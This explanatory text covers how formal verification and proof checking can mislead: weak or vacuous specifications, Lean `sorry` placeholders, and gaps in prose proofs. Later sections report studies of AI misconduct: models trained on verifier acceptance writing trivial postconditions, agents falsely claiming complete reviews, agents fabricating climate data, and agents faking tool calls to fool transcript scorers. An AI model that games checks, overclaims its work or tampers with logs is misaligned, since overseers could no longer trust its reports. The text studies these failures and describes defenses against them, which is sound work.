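A wrong program can have a valid proof, because a verifier proves only what the specification requires. As with unfaithful theorems, the problem is that the formal statement differs from what someone meant by it. A vacuous specification rules out no programs, while a weak one rules out only some of the wrong ones.

### The maximum of a list

Suppose the requirement is to return the maximum of a list. In Dafny, a programmer writes conditions on the input, called preconditions, after the word `requires`. Conditions on the result, called postconditions, follow the word `ensures`. This program, based on an example by Vempaty and colleagues, ignores the list and returns 0:

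```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Without a postcondition, Dafny checks only general properties, such as whether a program stops and stays within the bounds of a list. It therefore accepts a program that should return the maximum of a list but returns 0 instead of 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Adding `ensures result >= 0` doesn't help, because 0 satisfies it. That postcondition would also make Dafny reject a correct program, since the maximum of [-5, -3] is -3.

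A full specification needs two postconditions:

```dafny
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The result must come from the list, and no number in the list may be larger. Dafny now rejects the program that returns 0. Both lines are needed, because a program that returns the first number in the list satisfies `result in nums`, and one that returns the maximum plus one satisfies the other line.

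A precondition can also hide a fault. With `requires |nums| == 1`, a program that returns the first number meets both postconditions, but the proof covers only lists with a single number.

A proof without a postcondition can still be useful. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) mention that engineers have used VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, to rule out errors such as illegal memory accesses in a Linux device driver and two smart card applets. Such a proof misleads readers when they see only the word "verified" in a report and take it to mean that the program works as intended.

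### Three questions about "verified" code

Studies of models that write verified programs often report a single number, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues replace it with three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

Vempaty and colleagues examined a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three sets of programming exercises.

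| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of these, share with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of these, share with a postcondition that names a definition in the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, but the pipeline's prompt did not request one. The example in the prompt has only `expect` statements, which give the right answer for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so they are tests. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single number rather than to the pipeline.

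Most of the accepted HumanEval programs (1,519 of 1,625) passed the benchmark's tests anyway. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, only 5,819 of the 9,448 accepted programs that were tested passed. The other 38% failed, although a report could truthfully have said that Dafny had accepted all 9,448.

For the question about the proof, Vempaty and colleagues wrote a quick automatic check for at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. If that file defined `IsMax`, for example, the line `ensures IsMax(nums, result)` would pass. Because the check considers only names, it would accept an `IsMax` that is always true and reject the correct two-line specification above, which states the condition without naming a predicate or function from that file. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs, as Vempaty and colleagues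 point out. The 94.7% is firmer evidence, because a program without a postcondition has no general proof of what it returns.

Vempaty and colleagues also have their own pipeline, VCG, which enforces this check. They used it to write programs in Rust, where VCG can require a proof for every component. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Many of these programs probably failed because their specifications missed part of the requirement. But the researchers did not diagnose individual failures, and some may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

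### How common weak specifications are

In vericoding, a model writes a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 such specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Models translated many of them from another language or from ordinary prose.

They then inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. When a specification allowed a trivial program, the models wrote one, which was not cheating. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources rather than from models.

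These percentages are rough. The sample contained at most about 125 solutions, and a source with 60 tasks counted as much as one with thousands. It also included only tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the whole benchmark.

Fan and colleagues found fewer problems in a different setting. They gave three models C functions whose intended behavior was already described, either in prose or as formal preconditions and postconditions, and asked them to write everything else VeriFast needs for a proof. Of 2,727 outputs, 116 (4%) had weaker preconditions and postconditions than the description called for.

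Of the 116, 114 came from the 909 outputs based on prose, or about one in eight of those outputs. When the models started from formal conditions, they weakened them in only 2 of 1,818 cases. The figure for prose is less certain, because the researchers often disagreed about what an ambiguous description meant. Still, it seems much safer to give a model a formal specification that somebody has checked than to have it write one along with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues went further and prevented the models from editing the specification, since a model could otherwise replace a postcondition with `ensures true`.

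### Specifications that copy the fault

As with tests, a model that writes a specification from faulty code may describe the wrong behavior, and the code will then pass verification.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often wrong code satisfies a specification written by a language model. They used 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models each wrote a specification for every program from its code and a prose requirement, without being told whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make the verifier, Frama-C, reject a faulty program.

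| Model | Specifications with valid syntax (of 903) | Faulty programs accepted | Specification followed the fault | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Faulty programs passed in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of those 185 cases, the specification matched the program's faulty behavior. A separate program classified the specifications by running test cases, and its results matched human judgments only moderately well. But the people who labeled a sample of 150 specifications also found more that matched the faulty behavior (48) than were too weak (27). The models ran with their thinking mode off, so they might do better with time to reason.

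Rejection of a program was also poor evidence that the specification had caught its fault. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault. Many others failed because the specification was wrong or had invalid syntax.

Acceptance rates can mislead. For the 500 correct programs, Frama-C accepted 22.7% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone. Adding the requirement lowered this to 18.5%, and replacing the code with just the function's name, inputs and output type lowered it to 9.3%. Using the code alone gives the highest acceptance rate but is the least able to find a bug, because the model can only infer what the program should do from the code itself.

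In one example, the task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of size n. A correct program returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. Given only this code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, which builds each diamond from the next smaller one, GPT-5.5 defined the count in the same step-by-step way, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition and the formula agree. The unproved specification was arguably better. If the programmer had typed `+2` instead of `+1`, Frama-C would have proved a postcondition copied from the code just as easily.

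Wang and colleagues had models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before seeing the code, but this made almost no difference on faulty programs, where successes rose from 676 to 680. Letting the models revise their specifications after feedback from Frama-C raised the total to 799, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the feedback than without it. A failed proof doesn't show whether the code or the specification is wrong, so a model may change a correct specification until it fits faulty code.

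Reasoning in prose worked much better for deciding whether a program is correct. HoarePrompt, an existing method, has a model describe the program's state step by step and then give a verdict. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 with this method approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. The verdict is not a proof, but a reviewer could use it to decide which verified programs to examine more closely.

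### Training that rewards acceptance

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that a model rewarded for each specification the verifier accepts learns to write specifications that are easy to prove. They trained small models to add specifications to Dafny programs and compared the results with reference specifications.

Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for valid syntax and acceptance by Dafny raised the share of its specifications that Dafny accepted from 48.0% to 85.2%. The share at least as strong as the reference rose only from 26.6% to 30.7%. The model had learned to omit conditions that were hard to prove and to add empty ones. One program for a game board had postconditions such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. These are true whatever the program does, so merely counting postconditions would make the program seem unusually well specified.

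Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny can test this with two implications:

- Every input that the reference allows must also satisfy the new precondition.
- For those inputs, any result that satisfies the new postcondition must also satisfy the reference postcondition.

For a function that returns the maximum of a list, the specification `result >= 0` fails the test because it does not imply `result in nums`. With this reward, acceptance fell to 75.0%, but the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose to 44.7%.

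Of 115 failures examined from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the added reward, 60 had a weak specification, 51 had one that Dafny could not prove, and only 4 had a trivial one, such as `ensures true`. The weak category includes some cases in which Dafny could not parse the comparison with the reference. Obvious cheating had become rare, but incomplete specifications, which are harder to spot, remained common. These proportions may not hold for models trained without a penalty for weak specifications.

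The comparison requires reference specifications, and in this study another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote most of them. A specification can be stronger than a weak reference and still accept wrong programs.

### Checks for vacuous specifications

Engineers who verify computer chips faced this problem long before language models. In the 1990s Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed a way to detect formulas that hold vacuously, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a wider class of formulas. A formula holds vacuously in a model if some part of it could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold. If that part occurs only once, it is enough to replace it with either "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.

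The infusion pump's formula states that a bolus request is never active while the self-test is in progress:

`A[] (! (POST.POST-In-Progress && ISSM.BolusRequest))`

Replacing the bolus request with "true" gives "the self-test is never in progress". If the model checker also accepts this formula, the self-test never runs in the model, and the original formula would hold however the pump handled requests. Replacing the self-test with "true" shows in the same way whether the model allows any bolus requests. If the model checker rejects both new formulas, both parts of the original formula matter. Each rejection also comes with an example run that an engineer can inspect, such as one that includes a self-test.

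Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas held trivially in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings.

A similar test works for programs. If someone changes a method's postcondition to `ensures false` and Dafny still accepts the method, something is wrong, usually a precondition that no input can satisfy.

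Vacuity detection can miss weak specifications. For example, the postcondition `result >= 0` passes the check because replacing it with "false" makes the proof fail. Testing one part at a time can also miss a formula that is always true, such as "a request is either active or not active". If the request is active at some points in the model and inactive at others, changing either half alone makes the formula fail, so both halves seem to matter. To catch this, the check has to replace both mentions of the request together.

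### Running the postcondition on wrong answers

Another check treats the postcondition as a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns yes or no. A tester runs it on outputs known to be right and on outputs known to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues describe one version, Post2Exe, from VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust programs. This resembles mutation testing, but the tester changes the output instead of the code.

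For the list [5, 3, 7], the specifications from the beginning of this section give these answers:

| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `result >= 0` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `result in nums` | yes | no | yes | no |
| No number in the list is larger | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both of the last two | yes | no | no | no |

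Testing a specification with a single wrong answer is not enough. If the tester tried only 0, three of the five specifications would look equally good, although two of the three are weak. The check therefore depends on the tester choosing wrong answers that resemble likely mistakes and basing them on the requirement, not the code. It also works only for conditions that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time, which excludes some statements about all numbers.

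This check can find problems that tests of the program miss. Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe to 1,316 programs from VCG that Dafny had verified and that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) had specifications that also passed the checks, which covered preconditions as well as postconditions. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs do not establish that they meet the full requirement.

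### Formalizing assertions with help from the user

Programmers often describe a method's behavior in a one-line comment. For a method that inserts an element into a list, the comment might say that, for a valid index, the list afterward holds the new element at that index. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, present Monty, a tool that turns such comments into assertions a computer can run. It works in four steps:

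1. A model writes five candidate assertions.
2. Monty discards candidates that don't compile. A fuzzer, which runs code on many automatically generated inputs, then tests whether the code satisfies the rest. A candidate that crashes counts as one that the code violates.
3. A model translates each candidate back into prose and scores how well its clauses match the original comment.
4. Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. If both score well, it shows the user a concrete case on which they disagree and asks which outcome the user intended.

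In the list example, one candidate covered only indexes below the list's old size, so it did not cover adding an element at the end. The clause comparison detected this omission. Another candidate crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "no object", so Monty would prompt the user about that case.

It is important to keep candidate assertions that the code violates, because a tool that kept only those the code satisfies would turn every bug into part of the specification. Wang and colleagues observed this failure.

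Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 comments about 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, GPT-oss's first answer was right 85.3% of the time. When GPT-oss worked within Monty, 92.8% of the assertions Monty returned were right, although Monty sometimes returned none. Stronger models gained less. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 90.6% to 92.6% on a smaller set.

Monty did much worse on comments that Liu and colleagues had deliberately made false. With GPT-oss, 61.3% of the assertions it returned were correct, and with a smaller model, 22.7% were. The models tended to write assertions that were true of the code instead of translating the false comments. This is a serious weakness because reviewers most need an accurate translation when the code contradicts the comment.

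The experiments also provide little evidence about the questions to users. With GPT-oss, only 15 of the 541 tasks led to a question that could be scored, and a program that knew the right answer took the place of the user. A real programmer might not have thought about null elements until the question came up, and might answer by looking at what the code does.

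## Proofs with hidden gaps

People still write most proofs in prose, and no program checks those line by line. A prose proof leaves out steps that its readers can fill in for themselves. It has a gap where they can't, because the missing argument is wrong or nobody has found one. Gaps are easy to hide in ordinary mathematical writing:

| How the gap is hidden | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
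| "Clearly" | Boluses are at least ten minutes apart, so clearly no 60-minute period contains more than six | Boluses at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 make seven |
| Unproved lemma | "By Lemma 2, the alarm always sounds in time", with no proof of Lemma 2 | The lemma may be as hard to prove as the theorem |
| Case left out | From ax = bx, it follows that a = b | If x is 0, a and b can be any numbers |
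| Cited theorem that does not apply | 1/x is continuous for x strictly between 0 and 1, so by the extreme value theorem it has a maximum | The theorem requires a closed set, and this one lacks its endpoints |

Some gaps are plain errors, such as forgetting that x might be 0. But writing "clearly" before a step that nobody has worked out is fabricated rigor, because readers take the word to mean that the writer has seen why the step holds.

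### A false proof, line by line

This argument is supposed to show that if n² is divisible by 12, then so is the whole number n:

1. Suppose that 12 divides n².
2. Then 12 divides the product n × n.
3. By Euclid's lemma, a number that divides a product divides at least one of its factors.
4. Both factors are n, so 12 divides n.

Line 1 states the assumption, and line 2 only rewrites n². Line 3 cites a real theorem but drops the condition that the divisor must be prime. Since 12 is not prime, the theorem doesn't apply. Line 4 would follow if line 3 were true. n = 6 is a counterexample, because 12 divides 36 but not 6.

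If we replace 12 with 6 throughout, the theorem becomes true, but line 3 is still wrong. A correct proof would apply Euclid's lemma to 2 and 3 separately, since both are prime, and then use the fact that a number divisible by both is divisible by 6. A judge who checks only whether the theorem is true would accept the faulty proof.

### From bluffing to open problems

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The models scored very low while claiming success. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition problems to produce false statements and measured how often models "proved" them. Even the best model, GPT-5, treated the false statement as true 29% of the time.

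Models have since proved major open problems, so readers can no longer dismiss a model's proof as a probable bluff. They now have to tell a sound proof from one that only reads like one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level. Few people can have read hundreds of papers in four days, so more repairs probably followed. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

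Proofs published by people have gaps too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A computer verified it only in November 2026.

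### How well people and models judge prose proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct solution and a marking scheme, as competition graders have, and had them judge 1,000 olympiad proofs that people had already graded. When a proof needed all three votes to pass, 14.5% of the accepted proofs had failed human grading. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the proofs that people had passed, but a larger share of the proofs it accepted were ones people had failed.

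The one in seven is a share of accepted proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines the false acceptance rate differently, as the chance that a judge accepts a wrong proof. Suppose that half of the 1,000 proofs were sound and that the three judges accepted 400 of those 500. They would then have accepted about 68 of the 500 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 14%. As with flagged references, the number of bad proofs accepted also depends on the mix of sound and bad ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 proofs were sound, the same judges would accept about 80 sound proofs and 122 bad ones.

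Paying for a stronger judge might not help much. On a sample of 200 proofs, Grayzel found that two of the three inexpensive models, one of them GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although a sample this small could hide a moderate difference. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that small models, including GPT-OSS-120B, were either too inaccurate or biased toward proofs by certain models, while an earlier study had found that the strongest models judge well. The results may differ because Grayzel's judges could consult a correct solution. No such solution exists for a new theorem. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, in *Our First Proof submissions*, it acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

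Judges can also accept the same false premise as the solver. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university mathematics, asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Some models "proved" it by asserting that polynomials in x and y form a principal ideal domain, where any two elements with no common factor can be combined to give 1. But x and y have no common factor, and no combination of the form ax + by can equal 1, because it is 0 when x and y are both 0. Human graders noticed that the statement was false and gave these answers zero, while nearly every model judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another problem with a false premise, judges took points off solvers who had correctly refuted it.

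These are individual cases involving models from early 2026 or before, so they don't give a failure rate for current judges. They suggest asking a judge to look for a counterexample before it grades the proof. All these studies treat human graders' answers as correct, so none measures how often people accept a bad proof. The errors in the 47 published papers show that referees sometimes accept bad proofs.

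### What a machine-checked proof settles

Formalizing a proof so that a computer could check it used to take too much work for most theorems. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

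Lean would stop the false proof about 12 at line 3, because Euclid's lemma in Mathlib asks for a proof that the divisor is prime. But a writer can get past this with `sorry`, a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a statement for now without a proof:

```lean
theorem twelve_prime : Nat.Prime 12 := sorry

theorem claim (n : ℕ) (h : 12 ∣ n ^ 2) : 12 ∣ n :=
  twelve_prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow h
```

Placeholders are useful in drafts for marking unfinished work. Lean prints a warning at `twelve_prime`, but the editor shows a double check mark beside `claim`, whose own proof contains no `sorry`. A reader who looks only at the final theorem could think the proof is complete.

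The command `#print axioms claim` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three, named `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Here the list would also include `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, which according to Lean's documentation "can be used to prove anything". If the writer instead declared `twelve_prime` as a new axiom, a search for "sorry" would find nothing, but the command would list `twelve_prime`.

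The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | Catches errors and placeholders in the theorem's own proof |
| `#print axioms` | Catches placeholders in lemmas, and extra axioms |
| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs, which catches theorems that somebody added without a check |
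| `comparator` | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with one the reviewer wrote |

The last check is for proofs whose author might be trying to mislead the reviewer. The reference recommends it only for high-risk uses such as prize competitions, but it also groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones. The extra effort seems worthwhile when a regulator will rely on a model's proof. Some proofs also depend on the result of a calculation by compiled code. These proofs have `Lean.trustCompiler` in their axiom list, and neither `lean4checker` nor `comparator` can recheck them.

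Even after `comparator`, the reviewer relies on Lean's logic, the kernel and the checking software. These are the same for every theorem, and many people have examined them. But the statement and its definitions are new each time, so a person has to decide whether they mean what the prose means. Scientific American reported that a Lean check "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is reasonable for the theorem Lean checked, which Hales describes as breakdown "with forcing", meaning an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof doesn't show that the equations can break down without such a force.

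### Reading the statement of local smoothing

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published both versions. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus on average over a period of time, even though a wave can form a very high peak for an instant.

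In one standard form, it says that for every dimension n ≥ 2 and every ε > 0 there is a number C such that, for every initial shape f,

`‖u‖_p ≤ C × ‖f‖_(p,ε)`, where `p = 2n/(n − 1)`

Here f is smooth and zero outside a bounded region, and u is the wave that starts from rest with shape f. The left side measures the wave's size over all of space between times 1 and 2, with extra weight on high peaks. The right side measures f in a similar way, with a small ε-dependent penalty for roughness.

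To check the prose proof, a reader must follow every estimate in a specialized area of analysis. With the Lean version, the reader runs the checks above and then asks a few questions about the statement:

- Does it cover every dimension? Guth, Wang and Zhang had already proved the case n = 2 in 2019.
- Is C the same for every f? If the statement let C depend on f, it would be trivial, because both sides are finite and a large enough C always works.
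- Does u solve the wave equation, and does the left side cover a period of time? At a single instant, the inequality is false for small ε.
- Do the two measures of size have their usual definitions?

The second question guards against swapped quantifiers, the error that made the extreme value theorem trivial. Answering all four questions still requires someone who knows the subject, but it is far less work than checking the proof. The questions apply equally to proofs written by people and by models, however convincing the prose is.

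A reviewer also has to compare the Lean statement with whatever the document claims. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compared the Lean statement with the one in OpenAI's paper. In Lean, the algorithm's running time is at most 2 raised to a multiple of `n(log log n)²/√(log n)`, times a factor that matters much less. The paper gives a faster time, with `log log n` in place of its square. Either bound disproves the hypothesis, so the Lean proof fully supports the announced result. A document that cited the Lean proof for the faster time would look rigorous, but the proof doesn't establish that time.

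The same distinction applies to OpenAI's December 2026 papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that infinitely many such spaces exist, and that claim still depends on a prose argument.

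A Lean proof also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to a model's solution of a problem he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need time to digest it. An engineer can use a theorem without doing that work, but has to understand the argument to adapt it to a different system.

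## Reports and logs of work that was not done

Anyone with the files can recheck a Lean proof years later, but a test run or a code review is an event, and people who weren't there have to rely on a written record of it. When an agent does the work, it usually writes the report itself, and the harness that runs the agent writes the log.

### Claims to have read every file

An agent overclaims when it reports work that the record of its actions shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. A reviewer finds overclaims by comparing the report with the record. A false report of work is an overclaim even if the agent didn't mean to mislead anyone and its conclusions are right. An agent that reads 30 of 40 files and says so has not overclaimed, even if its review is poor.

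In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim, using a test called OverclaimBench. It has five tasks, each with a folder of files to review. One folder contains a software team's backlog, which the agent has to turn into a plan, and another contains mathematical proofs. The other three contain code or configuration files, and the agent has to audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure setup or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. Each folder is small enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not encourage cheating.

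Twelve models attempted the tasks, 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure what an agent had read, a program listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file of the task. A file counted as "touched" if a tool returned at least one of these lines to the agent or to a subagent, a helper that the agent had started. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The measure is lenient, because an agent gets credit for a whole file when a search returns one of these lines. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Failures are still clear, because an agent that saw none of a file's unique lines can't have reviewed that file.

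Each task also contained between one and four planted defects. These are the results for all twelve models:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |

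Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs misled the reader. Every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5's misleading reports all falsely claimed a complete review, and none simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and rarely made an explicit false claim (9.8%). Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

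The 67.9% comes from a mechanical count. The 80.4% also depends on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the wording of each report with the list of untouched files.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because Smyth and colleagues pooled all five, and some defects were harder to find than others. In the proof review, the defects were hard to find and many agents admitted gaps, which helps explain why agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects. Still, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time when they had not.

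In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to split the work among subagents were more likely to touch every file, but their reports were no more honest. When these agents left files out, 83% to 100% of their reports did not disclose this, depending on the model.

These rates don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. In a study of 20,574 ordinary coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, which Smyth and colleagues cite, agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That figure doesn't show how often agents' reports are false.

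In April 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had never taken, one of the early cases of this problem. OpenAI blamed the behavior on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for factual questions. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and they still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, but it did not carry over to long, tedious tasks that an agent could have finished.

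### Fabricated data and tool results

An agent can also make up the data it was supposed to obtain. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe 28 incidents from four systems they built for climate and earth science. In one kind of incident, a download failed and the agent filled the variables with random numbers, using names that made them look like climate model output. In one such case, the agent made up the data after reaching a paywall, and this was discovered only because a person read the final response.

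Other incidents were even harder to notice. In one session, the system received an empty table where the climate data should have been and still wrote a fluent answer without any climate model data. Early versions also invented lookup tables and cited real datasets as their source. Checking that those datasets existed would not have exposed the invented tables, just as checking that a cited paper exists doesn't show that it supports the claim.

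Kuznetsov and colleagues now scan the code that agents write and stop any run that replaces model output with random numbers. This rule has caught real cases. They also require a tool that can't reach its source to report the failure explicitly and name what is missing. The catalog gives no rates because the team recorded incidents as they came up and kept few logs in the early years.

An agent's report can be false even when the agent relays exactly what a tool returned. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the tool fetched only 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters. The agents could not discover either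 limit.

In 1,200 runs with three models, Jeffries tested how much the wording of search results mattered. Each result came in two versions, the original and one that disclosed the search's limits. With disclosure, the share of answers that overstated how much the tool had searched fell from 100% to 8%, and the share that gave a false total for the archive fell from 62% to zero. The clearer versions sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so disclosure may not explain the whole improvement. Disclosure failed when a user asked for the number of a scan and the result contained only the number of a document. Agents presented the document number as the scan number 94% of the time, even when a label identified it correctly.

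Nothing in the agent's record contradicts these false answers, so they are not overclaims in the sense used above, and they pass a check against the record. Jeffries gave three model verifiers 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimated page numbers. The verifiers accepted the answers in all 90 checks when shown the original tool output, and rejected them in all 90 when shown the clearer output. In the infusion pump example, a test command that stops after 20 tests and prints "all tests passed" would mislead the agent, the verifier and anyone who later read the log.

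Agents may also tamper with the record. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to alter them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### What a hash chain proves

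*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of logs in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second level is an append-only log, from which nobody can delete entries. The third is a hash chain, which links the entries mathematically, and the fourth is a log with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify. In the paper's tests, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

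A hash chain uses the same kind of function that identifies a file, but applies it to each entry together with the hash of the entry before. Here is a log of a test run on the pump's software, where H stands for a hash function such as SHA-256:

| Entry | Text | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Started 214 tests on version 3.1 | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | 14:09 Finished: 3 tests failed | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
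| 3 | 14:10 Sent the results to the release team | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |

Suppose that someone later changes "3 tests failed" to "0 tests failed". An auditor can detect this as follows:

1. The auditor recomputes h₁ from entry 1, and it matches.
2. The auditor recomputes h₂ from h₁ and the altered entry 2. The result differs from the stored h₂, which exposes the change.
3. If the forger has replaced h₂ too, the mismatch moves to h₃, because h₃ depends on h₂.

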